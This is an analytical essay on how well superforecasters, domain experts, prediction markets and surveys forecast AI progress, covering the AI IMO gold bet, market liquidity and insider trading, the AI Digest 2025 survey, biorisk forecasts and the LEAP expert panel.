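The experts were closer to the actual outcomes than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. Karger had thought this might happen, because AI was changing quickly and people at the frontier would see the changes first. If that explanation is right, an organiser should give domain experts more weight on AI questions.

The numbers also fit the explanation that the experts had no special knowledge of mathematics tests or reading tests and simply expected everything in AI to happen sooner than the superforecasters did. In the order of the table, the odds implied by the experts' forecasts were 2.7, 4.3, 3.1 and 4.0 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on every question gives probabilities of 26%, 21%, 46% and 7%, all within five points of the experts' forecasts, so someone with only that general expectation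 would have looked about as good as the experts did.

On the climate questions, the domain experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but there it made them less accurate. They forecast less than half the actual cost of hydrogen and 60 times the actual amount of carbon capture. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well and less accurate when it doesn't.

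One weakness of this comparison is that hydrogen experts and language model experts are mostly different people, so the first group's excessive optimism does not prove that the second was merely lucky. An optimistic leaning can also reflect knowledge. An AI researcher in 2022 who had watched one record after another fall had good reason to expect the next to fall soon, even without a view on how. Lifland regretted giving too little weight to this kind of pattern in the MATH contest.

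Four questions cannot settle this, especially since better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and contributed to the Olympiad result. The four outcomes therefore amount to perhaps one or two independent tests. The institute's recruitment of experts also makes it harder to generalise, because people who volunteer for four months of debate about existential risk may expect faster AI progress than their colleagues. Karger pointed out that selection could also have had the opposite effect, if the most worried experts were too busy to take part.

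The most informative test would use AI questions on which progress was slower than the superforecasters expected. If the experts' forecasts were better on those questions too, a general tendency to expect fast progress could not explain their accuracy, and they would have shown that they can tell fast-moving problems from slow ones. Progress was faster than expected in all four of the AI results above, so they can't provide that test.

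The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. It covers the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon capture again, along with labour force participation in rich countries and American spending on computing research. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the domain experts gave 9%.

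## Prediction markets on an Olympiad gold medal and on the best AI model

The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. Traders also bet on it on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, while Metaculus forecasters kept revising the date they expected it. Market prices can change with every piece of news, whereas a tournament produces only a few medians, so the markets show when opinion changed and often why.

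The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions.

### A bet for one bit

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in that contest. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

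They staked no money. The winner would get "epistemic credit", measured as the difference between their logarithmic scores, using logarithms to base 2:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none does: log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano

Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was unachievable. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds and seeing that in some years a machine could win gold by solving only fairly mechanical problems.

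Manifold soon had a market on the bet. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict both whether an AI would succeed and whether one of the men would say so.

### The price from 2022 to 2025

| Date | Manifold's price for gold |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% after one trader sold |
| July 2024, after the silver-level result | about 69% |
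| Early 2025 | 81–85% |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| 19 July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | 93% |

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. That was worth 28 points and a silver medal, though the systems had taken longer than the contest allows. The probability on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose about 20 percentage points when a news article, later retracted, reported the result early, and about 30 more when DeepMind announced it.

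In early 2025, with the price above 80%, traders argued over whether OpenAI's new model o3-mini could resolve the market to Yes by solving the 2024 problems. One trader who argued that it couldn't bought 10,000 mana (Manifold's play money) of No. Christiano then told Manifold traders that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

By July the price had roughly halved. Traders had some reason for doubt. In the spring, leading language models had scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that the best result on that contest had since risen to two problems out of six. Nobody had announced an attempt at the IMO, and some traders apparently took this as a bad sign. The silence was weak evidence, because a company planning an attempt has little reason to announce it beforehand.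 The market could resolve yes only on the July contest, so a lack of news in May or June should not have lowered the price much.

People remember the last price before the news differently. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* put it at around 40%, while another trader remembered it falling from 50% to about 26% in the final week. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, based on marking by three former medallists. Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its own model had received the same score from the contest's coordinators.

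For an event that happens, a price of 45% gets a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast. The superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95. This comparison favors the market because its traders had three more years of evidence. But even in early 2022, the market price was 40% to 58%, far above the forecasts of the superforecasters, the domain experts and both bettors.

The outcome also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Both models failed on the sixth, so one more hard problem would probably have meant no gold and made 45% look too high. Greg Burnham, who writes for Epoch, had given DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, and nearly all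 of that came from the scenario in which the contest had few hard combinatorics problems. The 2025 contest had only one, but general language models won the golds instead of AlphaProof. Burnham wrote afterwards that such models had improved at proofs sooner than expected.

People inside the companies were also surprised. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had thought gold "really unlikely in 2025". In 2021, as Steinhardt's student, he predicted that models would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Traders could hardly have got a confident forecast from insiders, since the insiders did not have one.

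### One result, several rulings

The same two gold-level scores settled different questions in different ways:

| Question | Condition that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts that an AI built before the contest won gold | Yes |
| Manifold, on public access | Some outsiders can run the model themselves | No |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows a win by the end of 2025 | No traded at 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades |
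| Metaculus | The system is open source | Neither July model qualified |

Christiano had published detailed criteria. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to keep to the contest's time limits, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. There was no partial credit. A company could grade its own work as long as the grading looked defensible, so OpenAI's result was eligible without an official grade. Christiano conceded the bet, and the market resolved yes. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which neither model solved.

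Even these criteria left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% under one version of the looser wording. Manifold had also opened a version of the market for prizes worth real money. A commenter on Manifold said it was closed because the criteria were not good enough for such prizes. That version apparently ended as "N/A", meaning that neither side won.

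Polymarket's rules tied the outcome to two outside contests. The IMO Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-sourced before the first day of the Olympiad, a condition Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund created by XTX Markets, reserves $5 million for a publicly shared model that wins gold. Neither July model was public. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders had traded about $1 million in this market, and in the last recorded trades a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent, so a trader who had bought Yes because AI was about to win gold would have lost nearly all their money despite being right about AI.

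Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets for verification, and its price was about 30 cents in spring 2025. A trader on Manifold asked why the real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%, and another suggested the open-source condition as the reason. The two prices are consistent if traders believed that a gold-winning AI had a 43% chance of meeting this extra condition (0.30/0.70).

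Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) addressed the public-access condition separately and resolved no on 29 July, but it had only 35 traders.

The open-source condition also complicates the most quoted figures about this forecast. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a list of the median predicted year for gold, as it stood each July:

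| Forecast made in July | Median year for gold |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 |
| 2022 | 2029 |
| 2023 | 2028 |
| 2024 | 2026 |

The list appears to come from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), where the median was still 2026 in early 2025, with half the probability between 2025 and 2028. If so, results from two closed models do not show that this forecast was too late, because the question covers only open-source AI. The 2021 median of 2043 is much harder to defend, because forecasters moved it by 14 years within twelve months. It would look sensible only if an open-source release lagged very far behind the closed models.

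### What it costs to move a price

In a thin market, there are so few traders or so little money that the price can stay wrong or one person can move it cheaply. The arithmetic is easiest to see with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. A well-known version is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, the total they have paid in, apart from a constant, is:

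C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The Yes price is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, and the No price is e^(n/b) divided by the same sum. A purchase of Yes leaves n alone, so the sum must grow in the same proportion as the No price shrinks. Moving the Yes price up from p to q therefore costs:

Cost = b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The market's sponsor chooses the liquidity, b. A larger b makes the price harder to move but increases the sponsor's possible loss. In a market that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 69 when b is 100.

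With b = 100, moving the price from 20% to 50% costs 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47. For that the buyer gets 139 shares, each worth 1 if the event happens. Suppose the buyer has done the research and knows that the true chance is 50%. The shares are then worth 69 on average, a profit of 22. At other levels of liquidity:

| Liquidity b | Cost of moving 20% to 50% | Expected profit if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|
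| 10 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 47 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 2,231 |

If the units are dollars, few people will spend a week reading about theorem provers to earn $2.20, so the wrong price can last for months even though anyone could correct it with a few dollars.

Manipulation is cheap for the same reason. If the correct probability is 20%, a person who pushes the price to 50% loses 19 on average with b = 100, which may be little to pay for a misleading headline. A trader who pushes the price back to 20% expects to gain 19 but has to put up 92, because No shares cost more than Yes shares when the price is low.

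Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead, but small markets there have the same weakness. Polymarket's market on Olympiad gold in 2026 had 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume by June. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* lists trades over about five days in May that imply probabilities between 60% and 83%. The trade at 83% was a purchase of 26 cents' worth of No shares, and the largest trade in the list was about $20. Because Polymarket shows the last trade price when bids and offers are far apart, that purchase alone may have set the probability that visitors saw.

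The 2025 markets were bigger. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets settled on Polymarket from January 2021 to mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered, an average of about $125,000 per market. The 2025 Olympiad market had eight times that average. On Manifold, the market on the bet had about 2,900 traders. In early 2025 a purchase of 5,000 mana moved it only from 81% to 82%, whereas in 2022 one trader had moved it 18 points. Under Hanson's formula, the 2025 purchase implies liquidity of roughly 90,000, although the rounded prices make this very approximate. Thin trading could explain odd prices in 2022, but it is a poor explanation for 45% in July 2025.

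Whether more trading makes prices more accurate seems to depend on how long a market runs. An essay in Asterisk (2026) examined 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, all on topics its author considered useful. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no significant relationship in shorter markets. The author suggests that popular markets may attract less informed traders at first, or that a large volume may come from a few people making big bets.

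Thin markets can fail badly. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 that averaged about $8,000 in volume. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week in late December. This was a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the market resolved yes.

Defenders of small markets reply that accuracy doesn't require a crowd, only one informed person who checks the price and has enough money to correct it. Under the formula, they are right as long as the reward makes up for that person's time, or the person enjoys being right. The 2022 Olympiad market is a weak example, even though its early price was closer to the outcome than the tournament's medians. The trader who sold from 58% to 40% thought the sale "a steal on the merits", and could have pushed the price to 10% with a little more play money. A price that depends so much on one person's budget is poor evidence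 of what informed people believed.

### Money that stays locked up

The same trader complained that the bet would mostly lock up money until 2025. Suppose a contract on some unlikely AI milestone costs 5 cents and settles in three years. A trader who is sure that the milestone won't happen can sell the contract, which amounts to buying No for 95 cents and collecting $1 at the end. The profit is 5 cents on 95, and the yearly return is:

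(1/0.95)^(1/3) − 1 = 1.7%

If a savings account pays 4%, the trader does better by staying out. At that rate, a No share certain to pay $1 in three years is worth only 1/1.04³ = 89 cents today. The Yes price could therefore stay at 11 cents even if every trader knew the event was impossible. For the same reason, a Yes share on a milestone that everyone knew was coming might trade at only 89 cents.

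Lock-up thus pulls long-dated prices towards the middle. It raises low prices, which adds to the favourite–longshot bias found on Kalshi. It therefore can't explain why a crowd would give only a 2% or 10% chance to something AI then does.

Manifold's staff responded to the complaint in 2022 by suggesting several ideas, including interest-free loans on small bets, loans against long-term positions and a fee on idle balances. Traders had loans by early 2025, and one celebrated their return by offering 10,000 mana for Yes at 70%. Among the exchanges that use real money, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a reward of 4% a year in 2025 for holding positions in selected long-running markets. When the rate on a position matches the rate on savings, the trader keeps the full 1.7% as extra return, which is still a small reward for the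 risk of being wrong or losing on a technicality.

### Betting on the best model

Much of the money in AI markets is bet on which company will have the top model on a given date. Asterisk counts dozens of such markets, with $25 million in volume, and judges their quality too low to help anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation. Kalshi's Olympiad market had attracted $88,019. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* found a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week.

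Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI uses Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answers they prefer. Asterisk objects that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure because it records votes instead of scores on objective tasks. This hardly matters to a trader, who is paid according to the leaderboard and has no reason to bet on a lower-ranked model just because they believe it is better at mathematics.

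The short horizon is a bigger limitation. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that a rival of the current leader will release a new model, and a 60% chance that such a model would take first place. The leader then has a 94% chance of still being first at the end of the week, and traders can price this quite accurately by looking at the current table. Over 13 weeks, however, the chance that the rival takes first place at least once is 1 − 0.94¹³ = 55%. The weekly prices could have an excellent record without showing whether anyone can foresee how good next year's models will be.

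The price also combines forecasts of model quality and release dates. If the rival postpones its launch by a week, the leader's contract gains value even though neither company's research has changed.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade in 29 series of Kalshi markets, some of them on model rankings. After 57 days, each model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. This is only weak evidence that the prices were accurate, because the returns cover every subject from weather to sport, and a program that can trade several times an hour may lose a lot to the gap between buying and selling prices.

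### Traders who already know

Some people know in advance when a model will launch. In the invented example, the rival's weekly contract should cost about 6 cents, but an employee who knows the launch is on Thursday can value it at 60 cents.

In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using the company's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune. AI companies have thousands of employees and contractors, many of whom could know a launch date or a test score before the public does. The contestant who learned GPT-4's score stayed out of the MMLU question because of personal scruples, but a market can't depend on traders having them.

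Some economists defend insider trading in prediction markets because it makes the price more accurate, which is what readers want. The employee's purchases, for example, move the price from 6 cents towards 60. That benefit depends on insiders trading. People at OpenAI knew their Olympiad score by the evening of Friday 18 July 2025. According to one account collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google DeepMind had learned that afternoon that it had a gold medal. Manifold's price still seems to have stayed at 40% or below until OpenAI's announcement. Manifold uses play money, so employees had little reason to risk their jobs by trading on the secret.

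Insider trading costs other traders money. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen or not, and 10 of every 100 traders know which. The other 90 are split evenly between buying and selling. If the event is going to happen, 55 traders want to buy Yes (the 10 insiders and 45 others), and if it isn't, only 45 do. A buyer's arrival therefore raises the probability to 55/(55 + 45) = 55%, and anyone who sells to that buyer for less than 55 cents loses money on average. Similarly, anyone who pays an arriving seller more than 45 cents loses money on average.

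If 20 of every 100 traders are insiders, the two prices move to 60 and 40 cents. Uninformed traders can then no longer profit from correcting a small error, so fewer of them try. Suspicion of insider trading can have the same effect even when there are no insiders. One commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a second market on the 2025 contest, suspected another trader of having inside information.

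## The AI Digest survey for 2025, where the crowd was close

In the winter before the 2025 Olympiad, the website AI Digest asked its readers how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Respondents staked no money, and the organisers took the median of their answers. Hypermind's contestants and the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters had both expected far too little progress on benchmarks. AI Digest's readers came much closer on benchmarks, though they did worse on questions about revenue, public opinion and dangerous capabilities.

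### Optimists with a one-year horizon

AI Digest publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI systems. It ran the survey with researchers from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Every question was about where things would stand at the end of 2025, about a year ahead.

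Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. While 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

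### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
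| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The second set of starting scores comes from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so 1.13 means that AI did better than the expert on average.

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the original starting scores would have missed by 40. Hypermind's crowd had missed by 38 points on MATH over a slightly shorter horizon.

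Some of the results are less reliable than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the test on some of the strongest models, so 1.1 may have been too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

Luck explains much of why the FrontierMath forecast looks like the best in the table. The benchmark has several hundred original problems that would each typically take an expert hours or days to solve. The answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark from Epoch AI and has the problems and solutions, apart from 50 questions that Epoch AI held back.

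People who forecast before o3 was announced had a median of roughly 10%, about 30 points too low, and o3's reported 24% exceeded it within weeks. People who forecast afterwards had a median of roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. The two errors largely cancelled, and the overall median was 40%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. If nearly all of the first group forecast less than 40%, only about a quarter of the second group had to do the same to produce that overall median.

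If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have looked much like Hypermind's for MATH. A survey opened in January would have produced a forecast somewhat too high for the end of 2025, but AI scores soon caught up. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026.

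The starting score may explain part of the later group's error. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but o3 scored at most about 19% on Epoch AI's tests, which determined how the question resolved.

A wrong starting score also explains about half of the miss on Cybench. AI Digest told respondents that the best system had scored 35%, because it did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The crowd expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, still 10 points below the result. Many respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, for fear of drawing scrutiny.

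The crowd overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that companies work hard to do well on this test and that scores usually rise fast once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and can't fully explain why the best score stopped at 80.9%, even though 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score, 85% by mid-2025, when the best score by then was 74.5%.

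More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
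| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk | medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "medium" on cybersecurity | low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "medium" on autonomy | low | 65% chance | Yes |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Only 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the result.

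Here too the starting figure was out of date. The survey materials used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the combined figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth implied by the crowd's forecast to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

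Some respondents may have misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025 rather than annualised revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did so and forecast $17 billion. But Cotra concluded that the mistake had made little difference, because the forecast was the supplied starting figure, which was annualised, multiplied by a plausible growth rate. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

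Public concern rose, but the crowd overestimated the final level about threefold. The size of the error depends on which months of Gallup's polling one averages. Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone, which would make the forecast twice the actual level. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

The three probabilities for OpenAI's ratings have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, and the question that worsened the average most, on biological and chemical risk, was hard to resolve. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that they would rule the question ambiguous, but the final results count it as a yes.

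Under the old system, a model was rated "high" if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped people with basic training enough for them to create a known one. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the respondents gave too little weight to the possibility that AI could help people with basic training create known threats.

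### A level AI had already reached

Specialists made a similar mistake in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%.

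Participants then estimated how the risk for 2028 would change if AI acquired certain abilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers finding and fixing problems in laboratory procedures.

The median participant did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to test teams of virologists, and found that o3 already matched the best of five teams. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

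Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says that AI passed some of the study's thresholds in the months after participants answered. The participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that was either already true or a few months away. They were wrong mainly because they didn't know the present situation. Nobody had yet measured a team of virologists on the test, so participants had to guess both how good AI was and how well such a team would score. The Cybench and revenue forecasts had a milder form of the same problem, since a forecaster who starts from an old figure will be wrong even if they predict the rate of change perfectly.

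The mistake matters because the two risk estimates fit together only if the threshold seemed remote. Suppose one person held both, and gave a probability q to AI matching the virologists in time to affect the risk in 2028. The overall estimate of 0.3% must be at least q × 1.5%, even if there were no risk at all otherwise, so q can't be more than 20%. (Group medians need not obey this rule exactly.)

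It would still be hasty to replace 0.3% with 1.5%. The experts gave the higher figure on the assumption that AI had done something they considered difficult. If the test was easier than they expected, that is a reason to find the result less alarming. They also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against attempts to bypass their safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

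### High scores and what people can do with them

A laboratory trial soon produced the opposite surprise. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt several steps involved in building a virus. It assigned them at random to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the AI models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts from 77 people:

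| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. A trial with so few successes can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But at a success rate of 27%, about 20 people in the AI group would have finished, so the crowd's forecast was clearly too high.

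The forecasters in this study overestimated how much AI would help in practice, whereas those in the earlier one underestimated how well it would do on tests. The results are compatible because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a written question helps with only part of a novice's task. The novice still has to describe the problem, understand the advice and carry it out by hand. The crowd was wrong to give a higher OpenAI rating only a 30% chance, but the rating reflects the company's judgement of what a model could enable, and the trial found no measurable help from the models of mid-2025. Later models may do better. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

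Benchmarks in other fields also leave out much of the work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and seldom require working on several things at once, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. An AI that outscores an expert on the benchmark therefore can't necessarily do the expert's job. But commercial use can also grow faster than test scores suggest. AI revenue rose much faster than the crowd expected, even though the crowd was about right on test scores.

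### Why this crowd came close

The short horizon only partly explains why the survey's forecasts were close. Hypermind's crowd missed the jump on MATH when forecasting only ten months ahead, and o3 exceeded the early FrontierMath forecasts within weeks.

Visible trends seem more important. The best OSWorld score had doubled from 12.2% to 24.5% between April 2024 and the end of that year. Extending the doubling for another year gives about 69%, and extending a straight line on the log-odds scale gives 54%. The crowd forecast 60%, and the result was 72.6%. FrontierMath had no such trend until o3's score, after which the forecasts improved greatly. Metaculus forecasters had likewise done well on MATH once they had seen Minerva's score.

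Respondents' optimism probably kept them from expecting too little progress, as most earlier crowds had. However, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This comparison can't show how sceptics would have done, because even the second group consisted largely of people who follow AI news closely. Optimism also didn't stop the crowd from underestimating revenue by half.

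Luck played some part, most obviously on FrontierMath. The same new models also raised the scores on all five benchmarks, so the results count as fewer than five separate tests. Most plausibly, the crowd extended trends sensibly over a short period without another jump as large as o3's. That takes skill, but the survey gives little reason to trust the same crowd's forecasts on a new benchmark or over five years.

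### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran the survey again, and it closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up the work of its developers). The questions concern the end of 2026, so they had no final results as of early December.

One of Cotra's January forecasts was for the 50% time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a software task, in hours of a human expert's time, a model can complete about half the time. The best model's time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every five months. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra already considered this forecast too low. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies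 a question from the survey, have given slightly better than even odds to a doubling time below four months.

Revenue also looks set to exceed Cotra's median of $110 billion for the three companies in December. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. The uplift question may be the hardest to settle. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight in its forecasts but acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

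Cotra had also listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of August and estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several systems earning perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad. Practical organisation was roughly on schedule. It was unclear whether AI could arrange a child's birthday party for about 20 guests from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 was still well beyond it. Cotra adds that the list favours tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

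## The LEAP expert panel and benchmarks passed ahead of time

AI Digest's readers came close when they forecast benchmark scores one year ahead. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a larger and more senior group, the LEAP expert panel, similar questions, with dates as far off as 2040. On two benchmarks, AI has already passed the panel's median forecast for the end of 2030.

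### Who is on the panel

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer five or six questions roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

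The institute drew up lists of experts whom policymakers would likely consult. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people listed (7%) took part, and others joined by recommendation. With so few accepting, the panel could easily have ended up with unusual views. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those the institute had set out to recruit. The shares for staff of leading AI companies were 8% and 18%. Reweighting the answers to correct for such differences hardly changed the medians.

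Experts receive $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000. Both can win extra prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent twice as long. On most numeric questions, participants see a recent figure and then forecast a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on one early question, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The report had put the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these are different quantities. A person who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect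 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The benchmark questions avoid this problem because published scores settle them.

### The forecasts and the results so far

The FrontierMath forecasts below come from the first survey, in summer 2025. The coding forecasts date from November and December 2025, and the time-horizon forecasts from April and May 2026. The superforecasters' revenue forecast and the newest benchmark scores come from Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025.

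| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
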